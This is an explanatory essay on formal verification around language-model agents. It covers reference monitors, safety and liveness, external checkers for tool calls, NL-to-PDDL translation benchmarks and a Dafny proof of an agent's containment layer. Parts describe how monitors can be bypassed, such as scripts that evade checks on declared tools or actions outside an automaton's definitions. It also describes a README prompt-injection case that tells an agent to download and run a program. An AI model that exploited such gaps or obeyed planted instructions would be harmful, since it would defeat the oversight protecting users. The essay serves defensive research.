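# Formal guarantees around language-model agents: how hybrid designs work and what they leave open

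## Background: agents, formal methods and the monitor between them

A language-model agent is a program that connects a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, to tools such as a database, a command line or an email account. Agents write software, answer customers and make payments, so their mistakes can destroy files, lose money or expose private data. One way to limit the damage is a hybrid design, which leaves the model's reasoning unconstrained but puts a check between the model and the outside world. People write the rules in a formal language, and the check blocks any action that breaks them. The approach draws on formal methods, which supply proofs about how systems behave, and on computer security, where engineers have studied how to run untrusted programs since the early 1970s.

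### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. If the model returns a final message, the turn ends. If it returns a request to call a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each call, and it mixes the user's instructions with whatever text the tools return.

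A tool call is a small structured record. One of Bolin's examples names the tool "shell" and gives two arguments, the command "cat README.md" (print this file) and the directory to run it in. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, likewise gives each tool a unique name and a schema that describes its arguments.

Compare that record with the text behind it. Before it proposes a refund, a model may produce several pages of reasoning in ordinary language, and there is no agreed procedure for deciding whether those pages are sound. The refund call has a tool name, a customer number and an amount. Whether the amount exceeds $200 is a comparison of two numbers, and the answer is the same however the model arrived at the call. The call is also the point where text turns into consequences. Amazon's cloud division makes this the basis of its own product in AWS's *Why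 Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*: the model cannot affect the external world directly, because a separate program has to invoke the tools. (Its messages can still mislead the people who read them, and a check on tool calls does nothing about that.)

A refund call is much easier to check than a shell command, because its meaning is known and a shell command can do almost anything. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, points out that existing monitors assume structured calls with known semantics and explicit targets. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, add that a check on declared tools misses a script that the agent writes and then runs. Their monitor works at the edge of the virtual machine that contains the agent, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all appear as the same file and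 network operations. This closes the gap but loses information about what an action means, since a refund appears there as just another network request.

### Models, specifications and proofs

Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* defines formal methods as a branch of mathematics and computer science that aims to prove systems correct. This requires a model of the system (a mathematical description, not a language model), a specification, and a proof or exhaustive check that the model meets the specification.

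*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives the standard formal description of a system, the Kripke structure M = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a set of states, and S₀ contains the states in which the system may start. R lists the possible transitions from one state to another, which for an agent are its actions. L labels each state with the facts that hold in it, such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". The specification φ is a precise statement about how the system may run, usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The question is whether M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ.

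A toy example shows both ways of answering that question. A system records two yes-or-no facts about a customer, "verified" and "refunded", both initially no. The action "verify" sets the first to yes. The action "refund" sets the second to yes, and the system permits it only if "verified" is already yes. The specification forbids the state in which the customer is refunded but not verified.

Model checking explores every reachable state. This example has three: neither fact holds, only "verified" holds, or both hold. None of these is the forbidden state, so the specification holds for every possible run. If the designer forgets the condition on "refund", the same search finds a counterexample one step long.

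A proof can establish the same result without listing states. The statement "if refunded, then verified" is true at the start. "Verify" cannot make it false, and neither can "refund", because it runs only when the customer is already verified. A statement that is true at the start and stays true after every transition is called an invariant. The same argument works for a shop with ten million customers, where listing every combination is infeasible.

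The description does not have to include the language model's internals. Dantas and colleagues note that some verification systems treat the model as a nondeterministic component, one that may output any of several actions in a given state.

### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent each run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends. They define a property as a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

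A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, if a run σ lies outside the property P, then some finite beginning of σ is already beyond repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. "No refund goes out before an identity check" is a safety property. Any run that breaks it has an identifiable step at which the money left, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that.

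A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and it has the opposite character. Every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

for every finite α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

"Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. A month of silence doesn't violate it, because the answer may still come. Adding a deadline, such as one hour, makes it a safety property, because the requirement is definitely violated if the hour ends without an answer.

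Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement "the agent only looks up records until it has verified the customer, and it does verify the customer at some point" combines a safety property, that the agent does nothing but look up records before verification, with a liveness property, that verification eventually happens. The split matters for agents because people usually want the task done (liveness) and nothing broken along the way (safety), but a monitor can enforce much less of the first than of the second.

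### The reference monitor

The idea of the monitor comes from a problem the US Air Force had in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be free to write and run any program they liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, proposed assuming that such a user is malicious and controlling what the user's programs can reach. The study called the controlling component a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of the kinds of access the user is allowed.

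Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it; any programs allowed to skip it become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

The study compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

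Even a perfect monitor depends on other things working. Anderson's is effective only if the system identifies each user correctly, the building and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. The trusted base (security engineers say "trusted computing base") is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee fails if the component fails, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

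For language-model agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) places the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor inside the trusted base, and the model outside it. The paper calls for the monitor to withstand the model as an operating system withstands a hostile program.

The trusted base can be larger than it looks. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system whose developers verified its core in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. Its list of trusted parts still includes the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data comes from, and the human reviewers. The monitor checks that an approval exists and then uses it up, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged well.

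### What a watching monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. Such a monitor observes the steps of a running program and halts it when the next step would violate the policy. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

A monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. It must evaluate each run without comparing it with other possible runs. It can't allow a bad beginning because later steps might make the run acceptable, since the program might stop before then. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

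Schneider describes the enforceable policies with state machines called security automata. The one for "no message leaves after a file has been read" has two states. It starts in "no file read", where every step is allowed, and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send. The monitor only has to store whether a file has been read. However, the program can get around the rule if it can send or read in a way that the automaton's definitions of "send" and "read" leave out.

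In another of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken payment for a service. An automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops acting breaks no rule. The definition of a safety property allows a monitor to satisfy many such properties, including this one, by halting everything at once.

Monitors cannot even enforce all safety properties. If the rule is "nobody waits more than ten seconds for this resource", a monitor that sees the tenth second approaching cannot prevent the violation, because it cannot stop time. Monitors also cannot enforce strict information-flow properties. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different, which a monitor cannot determine from the single run it observes. Monitors that claim to prevent leaks therefore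 enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run, for instance by attaching information-flow labels such as "secret" to data.

Monitors for agents usually refuse a single call and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors halt the whole program. Schneider considered refusing single actions and found that it does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. However, a monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later enforces strictly more properties than one that must decide immediately. Hempel and colleagues' monitor, for example, keeps a doubtful file change in a staging area while the agent continues, then releases or discards it once the consequences are visible.

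### A shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with tools for looking up customers, reading files, issuing refunds and sending email. The shop imposes three rules:

- Identity rule: the agent issues no refund until the customer's identity is verified.
- Approval rule: a refund above $200 needs approval from a member of staff.
- Outside-address rule: no customer data goes to an email address outside the shop.

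All three are safety properties. The approval rule requires that an irreversible action on any object be preceded by an approval for that same object, a form that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats as typical of obligations on agents. Exact wording matters even in rules this short. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* introduces a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less" but then gives a formal rule that permits amounts under 500, so the rule doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500, which the stated limit allows.

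Here is part of one conversation. The monitor records the facts the rules depend on, and the shop's login system, not the model, writes the entry about identity.

| Proposed call | Record at that moment | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up customer 312 | not verified | allow |
| Refund $80 to customer 312 | not verified | deny (identity rule) |
| Refund $80 to customer 312, after login | verified | allow |
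| Refund $350 to customer 312 | verified, no approval | deny (approval rule) |
| Email customer 312's order history to an outside address | verified, no approval | deny (outside-address rule) |

For the first four rows, the monitor needs only the call and a couple of recorded facts. For the email, it also needs the information that the message text came from a customer's file, which the call does not show.

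### The hybrid design

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* proposed an early version of this arrangement in 2024, with an analyzer that checks the agent's state against formal rules before each action and raises an error if the action is not allowed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the checking layer, or monitor, exactly as an initial state, a decision function and an update function. The decision function takes the tool's name, its arguments and the monitor's current state, and returns a response and a new state. A tool call can change the monitor's state only through this function. The update function adjusts the state after other steps of the agent. For example, it might withdraw the email tool once the agent has read an untrusted web page.

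If the monitor allows the call, the tool runs and its result goes back into the prompt. If the monitor denies it, the tool does not run and the agent receives a refusal message. The decision function never takes the model's reasoning as input, including its assessment of whether the call is a good idea.

The guarantee depends on the monitor and the rest of the trusted base. The shop could swap in a weaker model, or one under an attacker's control, and the identity rule would still hold on every run, provided that all refunds pass through the monitor and the login record is accurate. What such a guarantee covers depends on the rules. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no effect leaves the virtual machine without the monitor's release, whatever the agent does. They test by experiment whether the monitor releases the right effects, because that depends on a policy that cannot spell out everything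 the user wants.

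## Why the guarantee is placed outside the model

The monitor never takes the model's reasoning as input, although the model is by far the most capable part of the system. Researchers don't rely on the model to follow the refund rules or check its own requests against them, though a model that can work out which customer deserves a refund could presumably do either. Some of their reasons concern how often language models make mistakes, and these have become much weaker since 2024. The others concern the information a formal check needs before it can run.

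### Two technologies with opposite weaknesses

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, set out a research programme in which formal tools check what language models produce, and language models help people write the specifications and proofs that formal tools need. *Position*, a position paper for the 2025 ICML conference on machine learning, condenses this programme into the thesis that trustworthy agents require both technologies.

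The argument for hybrid designs is that language models and formal methods each supply what the other lacks. Training rewards a language model for producing likely text, which can be false. Letting the model look things up in documents improves its factual accuracy but doesn't make its reasoning consistent. Formal methods are rigorous, but exhaustively exploring a large system takes too much computation, experts need a long time to write specifications, and some parts of the world are hard to describe formally.

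*Position* gives the example of a car's locking system. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn a description of the system into a formal model. The result allowed the driver to leave the key in a locked car. A model checker found a sequence of operations that led to this, and GPT-4o used it to add the missing condition, that the door must be open when someone leaves the key inside. The corrected version passed. The checker could find this mistake because someone had stated that the key must never end up locked in the car. It would have missed a mistake that no stated property covered.

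In the full design that *Position* proposes, a language model also translates the user's requirements into formal language, several formal tools examine the result, and the process ends in a "verified action". The model is therefore part of the trusted base, because if it mistranslates a requirement, every later check will enforce the wrong one.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) divide the work differently. They suggest making the "execution kernel" (the formats of tool calls, the permissions and the code that carries out actions) deterministic and verifiable, and treating the model as an "untrusted proposer". In one of their scenarios, a user asks a coding agent to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README telling AI systems to download and run a program. When the agent reads the file, the line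 becomes part of the prompt, and the model may obey it. The survey concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

The same survey lists the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its standing instructions in the trusted base, which seems inconsistent with calling the model untrusted. I think the explanation is that what belongs in a trusted base always depends on the guarantee. The weights belong there if the guarantee is that the agent gives good answers, but not if the kernel enforces a guarantee that no email leaves without approval.

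### In the network, in a self-check, or outside

The most direct guarantee would be a proof that the model never requests a forbidden refund, whatever the prompt. *Position* lists three obstacles to such proofs. First, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Second, the number of possible prompts is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of a thousand tokens. Third, what people want from a model's answers is hard to express in a formal language.

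Randomness seems the least serious of these, since a proof can cover every answer the model might give. The number of prompts is a barrier to exhaustive checking, but the lack of a specification would remain even with unlimited computing power. A network outputs text, and whether that text requests a forbidden refund depends on whether the customer has logged in. That is a fact about the shop, so a theorem about the network alone cannot refer to it. *Position* recommends monitoring at run time instead, which needs little computation.

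*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), which concerns agents that act in the physical world, goes further and argues that true safety cannot emerge from within a probabilistic system. This is too strong, because a model that broke the refund rule once in ten million calls would be safe enough for most shops. The argument is closer to right if applied to guarantees, because a low failure rate on past inputs doesn't bound the failure rate on future inputs chosen by an attacker.

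The easiest alternative is to have the model check its own work, as many agents already do. *VReAct* (2026) points out that in the common ReAct pattern, where a model alternates between reasoning and acting, the same model chooses the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result is adequate.

There is some evidence that models are poor judges of whether a formal problem matches its description. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, to write formal planning problems and, in a separate call, to judge whether they matched their descriptions. The researchers checked 24 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the model had accepted three unfaithful problems and rejected eight faithful ones.

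Nguyen's *VerAct* compared self-checking with an external check in a much larger experiment, which covered 28,080 episodes with four language models. The rules covered harms such as exceeding a medication limit, breaching a financial threshold or skipping a required earlier step. The model proposes actions and a separate symbolic program verifies them. With this design, agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and never violated a constraint, while guardrails based on code generation reached 15.4%. Using a language model as the verifier degraded performance by 41%, which Nguyen attributes to temporal confusion (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%).

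The absence of violations is expected if the program is correct and every action passes through it. The success rate is more informative, because a check that blocked everything would also have produced no violations. The errors are informative too, because an ordinary program can add up doses and track the order of steps perfectly from a record. The experiment therefore supports external checking most clearly for rules about quantities and sequences, and provides much less evidence about rules that depend on what a sentence means.

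Newer models will make fewer such errors, but better arithmetic does not remove another weakness of self-checking. The model checks its proposal using the same text it used to write it, so a README file that leads the model to run a program may also lead it to judge that running the program is harmless. A program that compares a refund with a recorded limit has no input through which such text could influence the result.

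### The explicit-state argument

A more ambitious argument tries to show that the model could not support a formal check even if it made few mistakes:

1. A formal check of an action needs an explicit state and rules for how actions change that state.
2. A language model holds its situation as text in the prompt and as activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes the text.
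3. Neither of these is an explicit state with transition rules.
4. So the model cannot supply what the check needs.

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, makes the opening premise precise. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, use its standard definitions. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a has three parts: the facts it requires, pre(a); the facts it makes true, add(a); and the facts it makes false, del(a). The action may run only if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that every required fact is in the state. The new state is then

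γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The shop's $350 refund requires "verified" and "approved". If the state is {verified}, the monitor denies the call because "approved" is missing. Once a member of staff approves, the state becomes {verified, approved} and the refund may run. The refund makes "refunded" true and "approved" false, so the state becomes {verified, refunded} and another large refund would need a new approval.

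Suppose the prompt contains a message from the customer: "I logged in earlier and your colleague already said yes to this." The message leaves open whether "verified" or "approved" belongs in the state, so someone or something has to decide which facts hold before the comparison can begin.

But the argument has a gap. Although text and activations are not an explicit state, a developer can ask the model to generate one from them as a list of facts, and current models will readily do so in whatever format the monitor expects. The conclusion follows only if there is some reason not to rely on that list. There are three possible reasons: nobody can read the model's internal state, the model mistranslates situations into formal descriptions, or the facts that matter are not in its context. People often treat these as the same problem, but progress in AI affects them very differently.

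### If the internal state is unreadable

A model's activations have no labels that mark a number as "verified". Interpretability researchers have had some success in recovering such information, but nowhere near enough for a monitor to depend on. A model does not automatically become easier to interpret as it gets better at its tasks.

Even a perfect tool for reading the network's activations could not establish whether a customer had logged in. It could only show that the network represents customer 312 as verified. An attacker who tricks the model into treating a false login as real changes the activations too, so the tool would accurately show the customer represented as verified. Reading internal states might help detect a model that is deceiving its users, but the refund rule depends on whether the customer has logged in.

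### If the model mistranslates

For a while, mistranslation looked like the decisive problem. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to find a meeting day for three people. David can do Monday or Tuesday, Emma Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex Tuesday or Thursday. A language model translates this into constraints for Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas. The initial translation includes the days each person is free but omits the days they are busy. Z3 could then correctly return Thursday, when only Alex is free, because no formula excludes it.

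Zuo and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, Planetarium, contains 145,918 pairs, each with a planning task described in English and the same task written in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which lists the possible actions with their requirements and effects, and a problem file, which gives the initial state and the goal. The model receives the English description and the domain file and has to write the problem file.

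A generated file can be valid PDDL and still describe the wrong task. If the description specifies one tower of three blocks but the file specifies two towers, a planner will return a valid plan for the wrong goal. To detect such errors, Zuo and colleagues turn the generated file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, add any goal facts that the files leave implicit, and test whether the graphs match. GPT-4o's files were syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but they described the right task in only 24.8%. The best model the researchers trained specifically to generate these files, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

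Some of these failures did not come from misunderstanding the task. The models often declared types for the objects although the domain file in the prompt used none, apparently because published versions of the same domains use them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested a different translation. GPT-4o and GPT-5 turned plans written in English into Kripke structures, the state-and-transition descriptions introduced earlier, and each plan's goal into a temporal logic formula. A model checker then decided whether the plan reached the goal. With GPT-5, the verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, excluding the 6.9% of cases in which verification gave no verdict. With GPT-4o, the score was 51.5%, excluding 34.6% of cases. F1 combines the share of accepted plans that are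 valid with the share of valid plans that are accepted.

As a baseline, the researchers dropped the model checker and asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid. It scored 99.65%, gave a verdict every time and took about a third as long. The formal route made the verdicts worse because the translation added errors to a question the model could already answer almost perfectly. This result is evidence that self-checks can be accurate, at least for short, fully described plans.

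Ramani and colleagues did not measure whether the generated structures described the plans correctly, and they noticed some that passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The 96.3% figure therefore measures only how often the verdict was right. A wrong structure can produce a right verdict by luck, but that verdict is useless as a guarantee.

In 2026, Rosa and colleagues tested newer models on Planetarium's domains, using about 60 problems per setting. Each model could repair its first attempt up to twice, guided by error messages and a language model's criticism. The table shows the share of problem files that were semantically correct.

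| Study | Model | Initial attempt | After repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 24.8% | not tested |
| Zuo and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, specially trained | 34.2% | not tested |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5, shown one worked example | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

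The two studies used different samples, but GPT-4.1-mini scored about as badly in one as GPT-4o had in the other, so the newer models' results are not due to easier problems. Current models also seem to handle informal language well. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from limits in what the formal domain could represent, and a better translator can do little about those limits.

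The 24.8% figure is therefore no longer the state of the art. Dantas and colleagues still cite it as such in their 2026 survey, and they use the range from 24.8% to 34.2% to conclude that specification is the bottleneck for the whole field. That conclusion may be right for other reasons, but these numbers no longer support it.

The new numbers fall short of a guarantee, because sixty correct files out of sixty are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Errors also accumulate if the model has to describe the state again at every step. At 96.7% accuracy per description, and assuming independent errors, an agent gets through twenty steps without a mistake about half the time. The real figure should be better, because updating one fact is easier than describing a whole problem. It is still much safer to have the model produce a translation that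 people can review once, before the agent starts.

The results are also less clear for tasks that involve durations and numerical quantities, as refund limits and deadlines do. On such tasks, the pipeline of Rosa and colleagues accepted 98.3% of GPT-5.5's problem files, but only 6.7% matched the reference. A file that doesn't match may still be correct, because the comparison is strict and the same task can have several correct encodings. No semantic test was available for these domains, so it is unknown how many accepted files described the right task.

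### If the facts are not in the context

When the customer writes, "I have just logged in," even a model that translates perfectly can only translate this as the customer *claiming* to have logged in. The identity rule depends on whether the claim is true, which can't be determined from the conversation.

Better models are more likely to call a tool to look up information they lack. But the fact then comes from the login system, and passing it through the model adds no information and creates an opportunity for error or manipulation, so the monitor might as well query the login system directly. Facts can also change while the agent works. A member of staff may withdraw an approval a second after the agent has read it, and the prompt will still contain the old answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count this general problem, partial observability, among the main difficulties in verifying agents'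 plans.

The transition rules can also be missing. In all the Planetarium results above, the model received a correct domain file, so people had already supplied the vocabulary and the requirements and effects of every action. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a harder test that withholds the predicates (the kinds of fact that a state can contain), the preconditions and the effects. The model has to infer them from a general description of the task, the action names, the objects, the initial state and the goal. An agent in an unfamiliar shop faces a similar problem. If refunds are allowed only after the original payment has cleared, and nobody has written that down, a capable model may guess the rule from knowledge of how shops usually work, but it cannot know that this shop follows it.

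I would put little weight on mistranslation as a permanent objection, and a lot on missing facts. Better models have already removed most translation errors on small, completely described tasks, and will probably keep reducing them on harder ones. But improving the model does not add missing facts, such as a login record, to the conversation.

### Letting the surrounding system hold the state

Despite the explicit-state argument, the model doesn't have to supply the state, because other systems can. In the shop, the login system already supplies the state for identity, and the payment system and an approval form can supply it for refunds and approvals. The argument therefore affects where designers should get the state, but it isn't an objection to checking agents formally.

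*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps the formal check outside the systems it tests. Each task has a formal definition in PDDL, which the systems never see. They receive only an English description, which says, for example, that a server's current load "must be strictly less than its capacity", and they plan in natural language. A program then uses the hidden definition to check whether each action was applicable and whether the plan reached the goal. This check works even if the system does not understand the formal state.

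*SAGE* (2026) guards a robot planner with a symbolic record of the surroundings that is kept outside the model. Before each step, a program without any language model checks the step against this record and intercepts errors such as trying to place an object in a closed container. In a household simulator, this raised the rate of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already had more structure, because they proposed fewer bad steps. If this pattern holds, the average benefit of an external check will shrink as models improve, while the guarantee stays the same. Whether the check is worth having will then depend on how bad the rare failures it prevents would be.

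*VReAct* applies the idea to an agent's memory, which only the outcomes of verification can change, so a conclusion the model only asserts is never recorded as fact. In a pilot study of 47 runs, two configurations without verification answered none of ten questions, and all their runs ended at a limit on steps or tokens. A configuration with verification answered eight and declined the other two. Deterministic checks that involved no language model made eight of the nine corrections. The comparison is weak evidence, because almost any change that stopped the agent from looping would have beaten a score of zero.

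Other systems build the state by tracking where each piece of data came from, and robots have to estimate it from sensors. All of them depend on someone connecting the right records to the monitor and keeping them current. Those records become part of the trusted base.

The reply works less well for facts that exist only in language. A designer can turn some of these into records. If staff approve refunds by writing "fine, go ahead" in a chat, the shop can give them a button instead, so that a program can log each approval. But a person or a model has to judge whether a customer's message amounts to a threat, or whether a paraphrase in an email reveals something from a confidential file. When a rule depends on such a judgement, the guarantee is only as reliable as the judgement.

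## Proving the boundary safe for every possible model output

The monitor that enforces the shop's rules is itself a program and can have bugs. If its code confuses dollars with cents, it may pay refunds that the approval rule forbids, even when every record it consults is correct. A test would reveal the mistake only if it used an amount that triggered it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) replaces such tests with a proof about the containment layer, the ordinary software that receives the model's requests and carries them out or refuses them. The proof covers every action the model could request, in any order.

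### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney write their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks claims about a program before it runs. Their code represents the language model as a procedure that has no body and declares only its return type. This type, called Action, lists the kinds of action that the layer accepts and the arguments each one takes. Since there is no code to examine, the verifier has to allow for any value of the type, which is known as "havoc". A proof that succeeds under havoc holds whether the model is helpful, confused or controlled by an attacker.

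For the shop, a small version of the type could contain two actions. Refund(c, x) requests a refund of x dollars to customer c. Wait does nothing, which gives customers time to log in and staff time to approve refunds.

The real model produces text, and a parser turns that text into an Action or rejects it. The enormous number of possible prompts makes it infeasible to check a network exhaustively, but the proof here doesn't have to consider individual prompts. The verifier treats c and x as unknowns, as in algebra, so a single argument covers every customer and every refund amount.

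### The layer and its policy

The layer itself becomes a labelled transition system:

T = (S, A, E, s⁰, →)

Like a Kripke structure, it has states S, an initial state s⁰ and possible steps →. It also has a set A of typed actions and a set E of boundary events, the things the layer does to the outside world, such as sending money. In state s, action a may produce event e and lead to state s′. When the layer rejects an action, it emits a "no effect" event. Every action must have at least one possible step from every state, and may have several. For example, the action Wait can end with or without a new login.

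A policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′), which is true or false of a single step. Let V be the set of verified customers and P the set of approved refunds in state s, and let P′ be the set of approved refunds in the next state s′. The shop's identity and approval rules then become:

if e = Pay(c, x), then c ∈ V, and either x ≤ 200 or both (c, x) ∈ P and (c, x) ∉ P′

The condition on P′ ensures that each approval authorizes only one refund. The policy restricts the payment e but not the model's requests. Restricting the payment itself matters because a layer could write "refused" in its log and send the money anyway, which would satisfy a rule about the log but violate Π.

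### The refinement conditions and the theorem

Real code contains tables, error handling and other details that have little to do with safety. Moon and Varshney therefore use two transition systems with the same set of actions. The abstract system briefly describes a layer that obeys the policy, and the concrete system describes what the implementation does. Below, s and e are states and events of the abstract system, and Π_M is its version of the policy. For the concrete system, these are t, f and Π_I.

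Two relations connect the systems. R pairs abstract states with the concrete states that describe the same situation, and Q does the same for events. The implementation refines the abstract system if three conditions hold:

- **R1, initial states:** (s⁰, t⁰) ∈ R.
- **R2, steps:** if (s, t) ∈ R and the implementation can go from t to t′ with action a and event f, then the abstract system can go from s to some s′ with the same action a and some event e, where (s′, t′) ∈ R and (e, f) ∈ Q.
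- **R3, safety:** for every pair of steps matched in this way, Π_M(s, a, e, s′) implies Π_I(t, a, f, t′).

Every step the implementation can take matches one the abstract system can take, and if the abstract step is safe, the real one is too.

The theorem's one further premise is that every step of the abstract system satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions. Given that premise and the refinement conditions, every step of the implementation satisfies Π_I, whatever strategy chooses the actions. A strategy is any function from the history so far to the next action, so the result covers an agent that learns from each refusal and adjusts its next attempt. It also covers a randomized agent, because once its random choices are fixed, the agent follows one such strategy.

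The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary run of the implementation, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. By R1, the two systems start in related states. If they are related after i steps and the implementation then takes a step with action aᵢ, by R2 the abstract system can take a step with the same action that leaves the two systems in related states again. Repeating this builds an abstract run with the same actions as the implementation's run. The abstract system is safe for all sequences of actions, so each step of this run satisfies Π_M, and by R3 the matching step of the implementation satisfies Π_I.

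All the difficulty is in establishing the premises for a particular piece of software. The technique predates language-model agents. Moon and Varshney follow the style of IronFleet, a 2015 project that verified distributed systems. Their contribution is to apply it to the software around an agent, assuming that the model could produce any output.

### One refund through the theorem

Suppose the shop's code keeps a table of login sessions and a table of approvals, and stores all amounts in cents. R relates an abstract state to a concrete one if V contains exactly the customers with an open session and P contains exactly the refunds in the approvals table. Q pairs Pay(312, 350) with the real event "send 35,000 cents to customer 312" and "no effect" with "no effect".

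The abstract system handles Refund(c, x) by checking the policy's conditions. If they hold, it emits Pay(c, x) and removes any approval it used. Otherwise it emits "no effect" and leaves the state unchanged. It satisfies Π_M because it pays only after checking that the conditions hold. R1 holds because both systems start with no sessions and no approvals.

For R2, suppose customer 312 has logged in, the approvals table is empty, and the model returns Refund(312, 350). The code finds an open session and converts the amount to 35,000 cents. Because this exceeds 20,000 and there is no approval, the code refuses the refund. In the related abstract state, 312 is in V but (312, 350) is not in P, so the abstract system also emits "no effect". The events match and the states remain related.

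The model then returns Wait, and a staff member approves the refund. A row appears in the table, and the abstract system can add (312, 350) to P in the same step. When the model repeats its request, the code sends the money and deletes the row, while the abstract system emits Pay(312, 350) and removes the pair from P. If the model makes the same request a third time, both systems reject it. R3 holds throughout because Π_I is the same policy with amounts in cents.

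If a programmer forgets the conversion, the code compares 350 with 20,000 and pays without an approval. The abstract system has no matching step, because its only response to the unapproved request is "no effect", and Q doesn't pair that with a payment. R2 therefore fails, and Dafny rejects the proof before any customer makes a request.

### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal open-source framework for building agents. A PocketFlow program is a directed graph of components. After each component finishes, the framework's dispatch loop follows the edge that matches the action the component returned. The researchers verified this loop for an interface with four types of action. The policy leads to three invariants:

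- The agent reads only files inside a configured workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

A pipeline of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the writing. It read the code, wrote the specification and the two transition systems, and repaired proofs that Dafny rejected. It ran twice on each of two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that looks up documents to answer questions. To test the machine-written specifications, the model could see the code while it wrote the safety property in one run of each workflow but not in the other. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

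Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. In a test with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

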